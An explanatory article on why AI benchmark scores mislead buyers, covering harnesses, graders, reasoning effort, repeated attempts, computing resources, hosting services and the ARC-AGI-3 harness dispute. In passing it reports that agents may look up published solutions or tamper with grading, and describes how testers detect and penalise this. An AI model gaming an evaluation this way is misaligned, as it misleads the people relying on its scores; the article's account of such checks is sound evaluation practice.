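# Why AI benchmark scores are unreliable guides to professional work, and how to use them when choosing a model

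## What a benchmark score is made of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of grading the answers, used to compare AI systems. The tasks can be exam questions, bugs in real software, or office jobs such as tidying a table of sales figures. The result is usually a single percentage. Vendors, the companies that sell an AI model or a product built on one, publish these percentages when they launch a model, and buyers often choose based on them.

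Suppose a firm is choosing between two models, one that scores 83% on a test of office work and one that scores 80%. The firm can't tell from these scores alone which model will do its work better. The higher score could come from a better model, but it could also come from better software around the model, a more forgiving grader, extra attempts at the hard tasks, or luck.

### From a task to a percentage

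A model is the trained AI system itself, without the software around it. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It needs another program to open a spreadsheet or save a file. That program is the harness, which many sources call a scaffold. It runs the model on a task and supplies its instructions, tools, memory and retries. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, as a model coupled with a harness. The model reasons and proposes the next action, and the harness carries it out, controls what the model sees, tracks the state of the work and handles failures.

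In a sales-data task from *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of realistic computer workflows, the tester puts the instructions and input files into an isolated workspace and starts the harness, which passes them to the model. The model proposes a step, the harness executes it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finishes. The files left in the workspace are the output.

The grader decides whether an answer passes. It can be an answer key, software tests, another model or a person. For this task, it is a set of automatic checks on the finished files, in four parts with different weights. The files pass three parts but fail the reporting part, which has a weight of 0.21, so the task scores 0.79. A benchmark that accepts only complete work would give the same files a zero. *Harness-Bench* does give a zero if the agent discloses sensitive data or tampers with a protected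 resource, however good the rest of the work is.

The last step is an average. Where each task simply passes or fails, *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the usual formula:

success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

N is the number of tasks, and sᵢ is 1 if the system passes task i and 0 if it doesn't. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 83% means the system passed 83. A run is one attempt at all the tasks. Careful testers do several runs because a model rarely produces the same output every time. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of 85 engineering tasks, reports the mean of three runs.

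Some published scores involve more steps than this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into one index, and the office-work component starts as an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players, rather than a percentage. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that judge models check each submission against a list of criteria and also compare submissions in pairs to produce this rating. The firm then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 so that it can average the result with the other scores. An index score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that a model got 60% of the tasks right.

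### One model, many scores

An invented example shows how much each link can change the score. A bookkeeping benchmark has ten tasks. A model tries each once and passes seven, for a score of 70%. It fails one task because it saves a correct supplier reconciliation under a file name that the grader doesn't look for. It fails another because the harness has no tool for reading a scanned invoice. It fails the third because only three of the four parts of its cash-flow forecast are correct, and the grader accepts only complete work. We can now change one thing at a time and keep the model the same.

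| What the tester changes | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Seven of ten tasks pass | 70% |
| Task text: state the expected file name | The reconciliation passes | 80% |
| Harness: add a tool that reads scans | The invoice task passes | 80% |
| Model setting: lower the reasoning effort | Two long calculations go wrong | 50% |
| Output: tighten the length limit | One long report breaks off and fails | 60% |
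| Grader: give credit for each correct part | The forecast earns 0.75; the other two failures still earn nothing | 77.5% |
| Average: make three attempts and require all to pass | Two tasks that passed at first fail on a later attempt | 50% |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model may think before it answers. A higher setting generally raises both the score and the cost. A tester who states the file name, adds the scan tool and gives part credit can truthfully report 97.5% for the model that started at 70%.

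Real effects are usually smaller, and they vary a lot from link to link. Prompt wording matters little on simple tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares four public versions of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, and finds that they use different instructions and settings. When Epoch AI varied the prompts and settings for one model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about the same spread as when it repeated the test unchanged. Setup can matter more on tests in which the model works through many steps, where changing only the harness moved one model's score by up to 15 points.

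The service testers use to reach a model, often run by another company, can also affect the score. Epoch AI found one service where low, medium and high reasoning effort all gave the same performance because the setting got garbled on the way to the model. Other services cut answers short. A buyer who uses such a service also gets the weaker performance, whatever the published score.

A score also depends on the grader. The file-name failure in the invented example resembles a real flaw in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that a script could fail the test because the instructions never said where to save it. Strict format rules can even push a score below chance. Epoch AI lists one older model at 15% on GPQA Diamond, where blind guessing among four options would get 25%,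 because the grader gave no credit for answers that weren't in the required form.

Changing the grader can change scores even when nothing is obviously broken. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Most of the models on its index moved by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7. Changes this small are reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but less so for someone choosing between models three points apart.

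When a model attempts each task several times, the way the results are combined can greatly change its score. A model that succeeds on a task three times in four has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.25³), but only about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times (0.75³). So 75%, 98% and 42% are all correct figures for the same model on the same task. Anthropic recommends the at-least-once figure for tools where one good answer is enough, and the every-time figure where customers expect consistency. The at-least-once figure suits a programmer who can throw away two bad drafts, but a firm whose agent answers clients directly needs the every-time figure.

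A score can also lose its meaning even when every link is sound. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, so its score may reflect memory more than skill. Saturation occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. Scores can approach that point quickly. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to over 80% in a single year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

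### Three questions behind one number

People use a score like 83% to answer at least three questions: which model is more capable, which product works better, and whether the AI will work for a particular job. Each question needs different evidence.

To compare the capability of models, a tester should keep everything else the same, which requires running every model in the same harness, regardless of who made the model. Scores gathered this way carry information beyond the test itself. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, even across subjects that seem to have little in common, and Epoch AI combines them into a single index of capability. A model that beats another on most of a dozen tests is probably stronger in general.

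Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, are much more sceptical. They argue that model and harness produce every agent score jointly, so the score properly describes only the pair. Even a ranking made with a standard harness may not hold under another. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar strength. A correlation across many benchmarks mostly reflects large differences between models, which almost any decent test will detect. Their concern does apply to a gap as small as 83 against 80 on an office-work test.

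A firm that buys a finished product has less reason to care how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the harness. It wants to know how the two perform together, so the right test uses the vendor harness, one that the model's maker has built or tuned for its own model. Some benchmark makers decline to rank models at all for this reason. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a test of biological data analysis, presents its results as "the combined performance of a model and its harness". But a firm that plans to connect the bare model to its own software will use a different harness, so a score obtained with the vendor's harness may not carry over.

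The firm wants to know whether the system will do this job, and a score is weakest on that question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first and not on the second. Even the second may not predict performance on the firm's own tasks, which come with its own files, clients and half-written instructions and may not resemble the benchmark's at all.

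A model's pass rate can also be higher or lower than its acceptance rate on the same tasks, which is the share of outputs that a qualified professional or client would accept. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the grader marked it as a failure.

### Who publishes scores and who reads them

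Vendors are the most visible publishers of benchmark scores. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, its announcement included a table comparing them with other leading models. Tables from different vendors are often hard to compare. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found 231 benchmarks in the release announcements of 11 large developers during 2025, and 63.2% of them appeared in only one developer's announcements. A buyer choosing between models from two vendors may well find no benchmark that both report.

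Benchmark makers also publish results, usually on a public ranking that they run. Some makers are part of the business themselves. In the same count, 43.9% of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. The software company Zapier, for instance, created AutomationBench, a test of routine work across business apps such as Gmail and Salesforce, and maintains a ranking for it.

Third-party evaluators, such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, test models they do not sell, but some figures on their websites may come from elsewhere. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and copies other results from official rankings and primary sources, and it acknowledges that it knows less about how those results were produced. Artificial Analysis runs its own edition of Zapier's test on 657 private tasks and gives a zero for any task in which the model breaks a rule. Its scores may differ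 from those on Zapier's edition, although the two editions have similar names.

Many kinds of people read benchmark scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* mentions business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the engineers who build models into other systems. Regulators read them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, point out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A regulator looking for dangerous abilities wants to know the most a model can do, so a test designed for that purpose can mislead a firm that is buying an assistant for its accounts department and cares more about how the model performs in routine work.

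The most useful advice for buyers comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together ten governments' AI measurement bodies. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends automated tests as a baseline or screening tool, alongside periodic human review. Screening is a limited use, but it saves a firm from trying every model on the market.

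A buyer can first check how a score was produced and how much of it is due to the harness. The next steps are to weigh the vendor's choices, look for outside figures, and see whether the lead is larger than chance would produce. The buyer can then ask whether the test is sound, whether a professional would accept a passing answer, and how closely the tasks resemble paid work. Scores that hold up are enough to rule out clearly unsuitable models and leave a shortlist, and a trial on the firm's own work can decide among the models on it.

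## Finding out how a score was produced

A launch table has room for little more than names and percentages, so vendors put the test conditions in footnotes or in the system card, a long technical document released with a new model. The benchmark developer's website has other details. Eight conditions are worth looking for: the version and subset of the benchmark, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the tools and web access, the limits on time and length, the computing resources, the service used to access the model, and the grader. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* is a good example, disclosing most of these for an index of three coding tests.

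### Version, subset and reasoning effort

A benchmark's name isn't enough to identify the test. Artificial Analysis changed its coding index seven times between May and November 2026. In one July change, it stopped giving partial credit on a set of questions about code and required answers to meet every criterion, so an unchanged model could lose points.

Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work, now uses version numbers to show which scores are comparable. When the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, testers have to run the models again. When the second changes, they can regrade saved answers, and when only the third changes, the old scores remain valid. A "Terminal-Bench" score with no version number could come from any of several different tests.

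Testers also leave tasks out. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its older models because of infrastructure trouble. Suppose a model passes 334 of the 477, which is 70.0%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the missing 23. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI added that Fable's result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model, which takes over when the first model doesn't answer. Counting those nine as failures would lower Fable's score, while counting the fallback model's answers could raise or lower it.

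Reasoning effort can change a score far more than a few missing tasks can. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 11.5% on the coding test FrontierCode Diamond at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% at every setting, so a buyer can't assume that another model will gain as much.

More effort doesn't always help, either. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its second-highest effort setting, Xhigh, for $14.19 per task, and 45.7% at Max for $44.70. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports a score of 45.3% at the High setting, where the average task cost $6.72. A firm that plans to pay for High should use the High score, even if the launch table has a better one.

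Developers usually state the effort setting in a general note under the table or in the system card. Artificial Analysis lists each setting in its own row, so readers don't have to look for it.

### Several attempts

The at-least-once figure climbs quickly as a tester allows more attempts. With a 60% chance on each try and five independent tries, it is

1 − (1 − 0.6)⁵ = 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

Many technical sources call this figure pass@5, and the single-attempt figure pass@1. Artificial Analysis instead averages three attempts at each task, which makes the score steadier but doesn't raise it.

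Real gains from repeated attempts are often much smaller than the formula gives. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If each attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96%. The newer GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. Three more attempts therefore solved about 29% of the tasks that Sol had failed, but about 93% of those that Astra had failed.

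Attempts at the same task aren't independent, because the model has the same gaps in knowledge, the same ambiguous instruction and the same missing tool each time. A failure on the first attempt is a sign that the task is hard for this model, so the second attempt is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, a model always passes six tasks out of ten and never passes the other four, so its score is 60% whether it gets one attempt or a hundred. In a milder case, it has a 90% chance of passing each task in one half of the benchmark and a 30% chance on each task in the other half. Its average score on one attempt is again 60%, but five attempts raise it to about 92%, instead of the 99% that independent attempts would give.

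Even a real gain may not help the buyer. A benchmark has a grader to identify which of the five attempts passed, but a firm that asks for five versions of a contract summary has to choose between them without one. If it picks one at random, its chance of a correct summary is still 60%.

The gain depends on how well someone can check the work. Suppose 60% of a model's drafts are correct, and a reviewer approves every correct draft but also half of the wrong ones. The reviewer keeps asking for new drafts, up to five, until one seems right. Since 60% of drafts are correct and approved and 20% are wrong and approved, three in four approved drafts are correct. The firm therefore ends up with about 75%, even assuming independent tries, and pays for the extra drafts and the reviewer's time. A programmer with a thorough set of software tests can get much closer to the at-least-once figure, and a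 bookkeeper can too if the only likely errors are ones that stop the accounts from balancing. For a market analysis or a letter to a client, any check may take nearly as much work as redoing the task.

A vendor can also run the whole benchmark several times and report the best score. This is harder for outsiders to detect than letting the model retry individual tasks.

### Tools, web access and limits

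The row label usually shows whether the model had tools or web access, as "with tools" or "no tools". A calculator or search engine can legitimately raise a score, and the result is still relevant to a firm that will give the model the same tools. But if the benchmark's answers are online, a model with web access can look them up. Epoch AI warns that an agent may find the original dataset, or a site that has copied it, and that testers have to keep updating their lists of blocked sites.

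Artificial Analysis lets agents use the internet on FrontierCode but gives a zero to any attempt in which the agent looked up the published solution. On Terminal-Bench, a judge model reads the full record of each passing attempt to check whether the agent fetched the answer or tampered with the grading. Reading a software library's documentation is allowed. A launch table labeled only "with tools" doesn't show whether anyone checked for looked-up answers or tampering.

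Limits on time and length affect models differently. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in its run on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet sometimes ran out of time or reached its output limit. The maintainers hadn't enabled a setting that allows longer outputs, and they acknowledge that it might have helped. Artificial Analysis gives a zero to any attempt that exceeds the time limit, so a slow model can lose points on work it might have finished. That is fair for a buyer who has similar deadlines, but it misleads one who can leave a job running overnight. The limits are more likely to be listed in the benchmark's documentation than in a vendor's table.

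### Computing resources

When a model has to install and run programs, the computer it works on can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official ranking, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system killed a task the moment it exceeded those amounts, while the service used for the official ranking tolerated short overruns.

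Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from the strict ceiling to no ceiling, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell at each step, from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points in total.

Fewer crashes explain only part of that rise. Raising the limit to three times the specified resources cut errors to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than it could have by chance, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4, so more than 2 of those points must have come from something other than fewer crashes.

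Extra memory let the model use approaches that had been impossible before. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but otherwise the task runs out of memory during installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and don't need the packages. Raising the resources to about three times the specified amount makes the test more reliable. Raising them further makes the test easier and favours models that rely on heavy tools. Both versions are meaningful tests, but a firm that will run its agents on small, cheap machines should give more weight to the strict one.

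The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Its rigorous tests covered only its own models, and the effect went in the same direction for all of them but varied in size. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when it is busy, but it didn't measure this. It advises scepticism about leads below 3 points on such coding tests until the testers have documented and matched their setups. This advice is easier to trust because a vendor has little commercial reason to cast doubt on its own leaderboard positions.

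Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose a setting generous enough not to affect the scores. They also gave every task the same eight-hour limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. They fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two with public solutions and two that every recent model could solve every time. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and outputs that exceed the length limit. Two testers who follow the 4.0 specification should get more similar scores than two testers of 2.0 did, but only if they enforce it in the same way.

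### The service and the grader

Epoch AI measured the 74% to 80% range on GPQA Diamond using gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The difference between the lowest and highest scores is about 12 questions, which is too few to be statistically significant. The choice of company to host the model had a larger effect.

Epoch AI ran several downloadable models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts rejected requests because of traffic limits, and some returned empty answers. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, and several hosts allow fewer. Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the more established Qwen3.

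Epoch AI counted a question as failed if the service still returned an error after three retries, which it doesn't do for the scores on its own website. Part of the difference it found therefore reflects the reliability of the service rather than the quality of the answers. The models it tested date from 2025, and hosts may have fixed those faults since, but the problems with new models are likely to recur with each release. They affect downloadable models much more than models that buyers normally get from the vendor.

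Even the vendor's own service may offer more than one interface, and scores can differ between them. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one that many programs use. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. A buyer's software may well use the older kind of interface.

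The service can also change which model answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Outside testers of the earlier Fable 5 found that the service refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, charts a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, so a "Fable" score on that benchmark would be a score for Opus. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* handles this well by labelling its result "Max, Default Fallback", so readers know the effort setting and what happens after a refusal.

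The last condition is the grader, and the best place to find it is the benchmark's methodology page. The most important detail is how the grader gives partial credit. In the Artificial Analysis edition of FrontierCode 2.0, an attempt that fails any essential check gets zero, and one that passes them all gets between 70% and 100%. An agent that passes the essential checks on half of its attempts could score anywhere from 35% to 50%. When another model does the grading, it also matters which model it is. For its questions about code, Artificial Analysis names the judge, takes five votes on each criterion and discloses that it reworded 127 of the 1,306 criteria to get more consistent verdicts.

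### Applying the list to a launch table

OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, a model it has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, comes with detailed notes. They cover the eight conditions unevenly.

| Condition | What OpenAI discloses |
|---|---|
| Version and subset | OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer: a dated version, with only the tasks that work offline |
| Reasoning effort | Scores are the maximum at any effort |
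| Attempts | SRE-Bench: results for one attempt and for four |
| Tools and web access | Humanity's Last Exam with tools; ScreenSpot-Pro without |
| Time and length limits | OSWorld 2.0: roughly 40 minutes per task, but not the time allowed |
| Computing resources | Terminal-Bench 4.0: only the version number |
| Service | OpenAI's research environment or its public interface for developers |
| Grader | HealthBench Professional, a medical test: GPT-5.4, with an adjustment for answer length |

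Several of the notes show that two numbers in the same row came from different conditions. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, the Claude scores reflect three changes to the test. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI let Claude Opus 5 answer when the service refused a request to Claude Fable 5.1, so part of Fable's 58.1% may belong to Opus. On FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI gave Astra additional instructions to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary files and aim for "clean, mergeable code", which is close to what the test rewards. OpenAI says that the instructions resemble those in its own coding product and that it didn't optimise them for the test, and both points count in its favour. For ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, OpenAI says it changed two settings but doesn't say which.

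The row most relevant to an office is AutomationBench, where Astra scores 41.4% and Fable 5.1 scores 31.4%. The row has no footnote, so a buyer can't tell from the table which edition OpenAI used, which effort level produced either score, how many attempts each model had or how long it could work. The general note about maximum scores doesn't help much with cost, because one model's best setting may be many times more expensive than another's. The ten-point lead is larger than the gain from extra memory in Anthropic's experiment, but smaller than the 19-point gap between Fable 5's lowest and highest effort on a coding test. The lead may well be real, but the buyer should still ask OpenAI for the effort level and the cost per task before relying on it.

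Anthropic's November 2026 table for Fable 5.2 has similar gaps, and much of the detail is in a 264-page system card. Franzen (2026) points out in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable's coding score came from Xhigh effort and the score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from Medium. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, the companies used different tasks. Vonk adds that the cybersecurity and biology figures in the Fable column are for Mythos, which most buyers can't get.

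A buyer can use the system card to correct the coding comparison. At the Xhigh setting, Fable leads GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 by 6.3 points (49.1% to 42.8%). At High, which costs less than half as much per task, the lead is 2.5 points. Anthropic's own engineers advise scepticism about leads below 3 points.

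## Separating the model from the harness

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the test, gives both scores. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

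An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both the share of games a model finishes and how many actions it takes on each level compared with a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. A model that takes many unnecessary actions to finish a level loses points.

### Astra's two sets of scores

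ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model sees the game, chooses an action and can write notes that stay available for the rest of the game. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, turns on features the vendor designed for long conversations. With Astra, it keeps the private reasoning the model writes before each action and condenses the history when the history gets too long. The adapter uses the model the way OpenAI intended, but it isn't fully a vendor harness because ARC Prize runs it.

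| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, Max and High. The difference is 35.9 points with both harnesses at Max and 80.5 points with both at Low.

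The effort setting matters a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter, where all six scores are within about 3 points of each other. ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run rather than an average of several, so the order of those six probably means little. Even with effort set to None, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. On this test, a buyer would have gained more from connecting the model well than from paying for maximum effort.

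Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that it solved in both harnesses. Overall, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast.

### What the standard harness discarded

OpenAI had published the explanation two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time, had scored only 7.8% on the official ranking, which puzzled the company because Sol had beaten several commercial video games and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI examined Sol's attempts and found that two features of the official harness caused much of the poor performance.

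After each action, the harness discarded all of the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol could lose what it had learned early in a game.

An office equivalent would be a year-end reconciliation in which a new bookkeeper takes over after every entry, with the ledger and a few sticky notes but no working papers. The job can still get done, but each bookkeeper spends most of the time finding out what the last one knew.

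OpenAI changed both features. It kept the reasoning between actions, and it replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which summarises the history when it gets too long. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official ranking had solved more than the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

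OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score. But ARC Prize, an outside tester, later got results in the same direction for Astra, which makes the explanation much more convincing.

OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the changes, so it is less clear how much each contributes. In the Astra table, the adapter raises the score at an effort setting of None from 35.2% to 96.7%. If None really does switch off private reasoning, the adapter has none to keep, and most of that rise would have to come from the way it handles the history. Astra also did better in the standard harness at None than at Low. This could be chance, or the model may do more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the harness keeps, when private reasoning is off. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation.

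### The comparison that went wrong

When Astra came out, many reports mistakenly compared its 99.9%, which came from the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the error and acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage had made it.

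Astra still scores about eight times as high as Sol when both use the same harness, a lead of 55 points. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which come from different harnesses, inflates that lead to nearly thirteen times, or 92 points.

Astra's 99.9% can't be compared with the 38.3% that Sol reached with OpenAI's two settings either, because the models played different games. Sol played the 25 public games, which anyone can download, while Astra's score is for the Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize keeps off the internet and uses for its official ranking. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects lower scores on them, but in the official harness Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the Semi-Private set (7.8%). A buyer therefore can't use a rule of thumb to convert a score on one set into a score on the other.

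The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has a similar problem. The article ranks Sol's 38.3% above the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 got on the official ranking. It mentions that OpenAI used its own harness, but the two models also played different games.

### Should every model get the same harness?

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness makes the comparison between vendors consistent. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize is trying to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, and it believes a system with such intelligence should be able to manage under these conditions.

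The organisation also had good reason to be wary of special software. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an earlier test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness. The model scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the high score came mostly from the designers' intelligence.

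OpenAI replies that a minimal harness isn't neutral. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and it deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. When a test removes that reasoning, it measures the model in a condition that most customers never encounter. OpenAI adds that it had already traced at least one other surprisingly low public score to a harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

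Giving every model the same harness is fair only if it lowers all their scores by about the same amount, which is in doubt here. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. If so, the common harness may have lowered Sol's score more than Opus 5's, and the ranking between them would partly reflect the interface.

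François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use and that the vendor hadn't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He said that using different settings for different vendors creates "a potential parity issue", but that this is acceptable if the tester reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results for Astra under separate labels.

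That distinction is useful to buyers because keeping a model's reasoning helps with almost any long job, while a tool that recognises one puzzle's pieces helps only with that puzzle. For a firm choosing a model for professional work, OpenAI has the better argument, provided the firm's own software turns on the same settings.

### Nvidia's 100%

The chipmaker Nvidia reports an even larger difference. It says Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 inside AVO, a harness the company first built to improve the low-level code that runs on its chips. The announcement's subtitle describes a rise from "a 30% model baseline" to 100%. AVO has a memory that persists when the conversation gets too long, and a supervisor that checks for unproductive loops and can suggest another approach.

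The 30% figure is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Several things changed between the two results besides the harness:

| | ARC Prize's result | Nvidia's result |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.16% | 100% |
| Games | Official ranking (Semi-Private) | 25 public games |
| Reasoning effort | High, the only setting tested | A different setting, not named |
| Harness | ARC Prize's own | AVO, with memory and a supervisor |

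Further down, Nvidia warns readers not to treat the gap as a measurement of AVO's contribution and says it has no result on the non-public games. Developers can study the public games while building a harness. Nvidia says that AVO gave the model no description of the rules or goals and used the same underlying agent as in the chip work. Both make it less likely that the harness was designed around the answers, but a result on the non-public games would be stronger evidence.

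Opus 5 also completed all 183 public levels with another harness, VISTA, taking 7,542 actions compared with 6,624 with AVO. The two harnesses have different memories and show the game to the model in different ways, so AVO's particular design was probably not essential. Opus 5 seems to have already had the ability to complete the levels, given a harness that let it build on what it had learned. But the difference between 30% and 100% doesn't measure how much the harness contributed.

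### Tests where the harness hardly mattered

The best controlled evidence from coding work suggests that the model matters more than the harness, though ARC-AGI-3 could easily give a buyer the opposite impression.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. Most earlier studies lack these repeats. A model's results vary from run to run even in the same harness, so a tester who swaps the harness once and sees a 4-point change can't tell whether the harness caused it.

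The first of the three harnesses, Claude Code, is Anthropic's coding product and therefore a vendor harness for the Claude models. OpenCode is an open-source product with a similar range of features. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line and doesn't shorten long conversations. All three ran offline on SWE-bench Verified, which Liu and Han split into the 45 hardest tasks and 447 others.

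No harness was consistently ahead. On the hard tasks, each of the three was best for two models, and two harnesses tied on the seventh model. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses differed by at most 1.5 points. In a typical comparison, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness, while swapping the model changed 26%.

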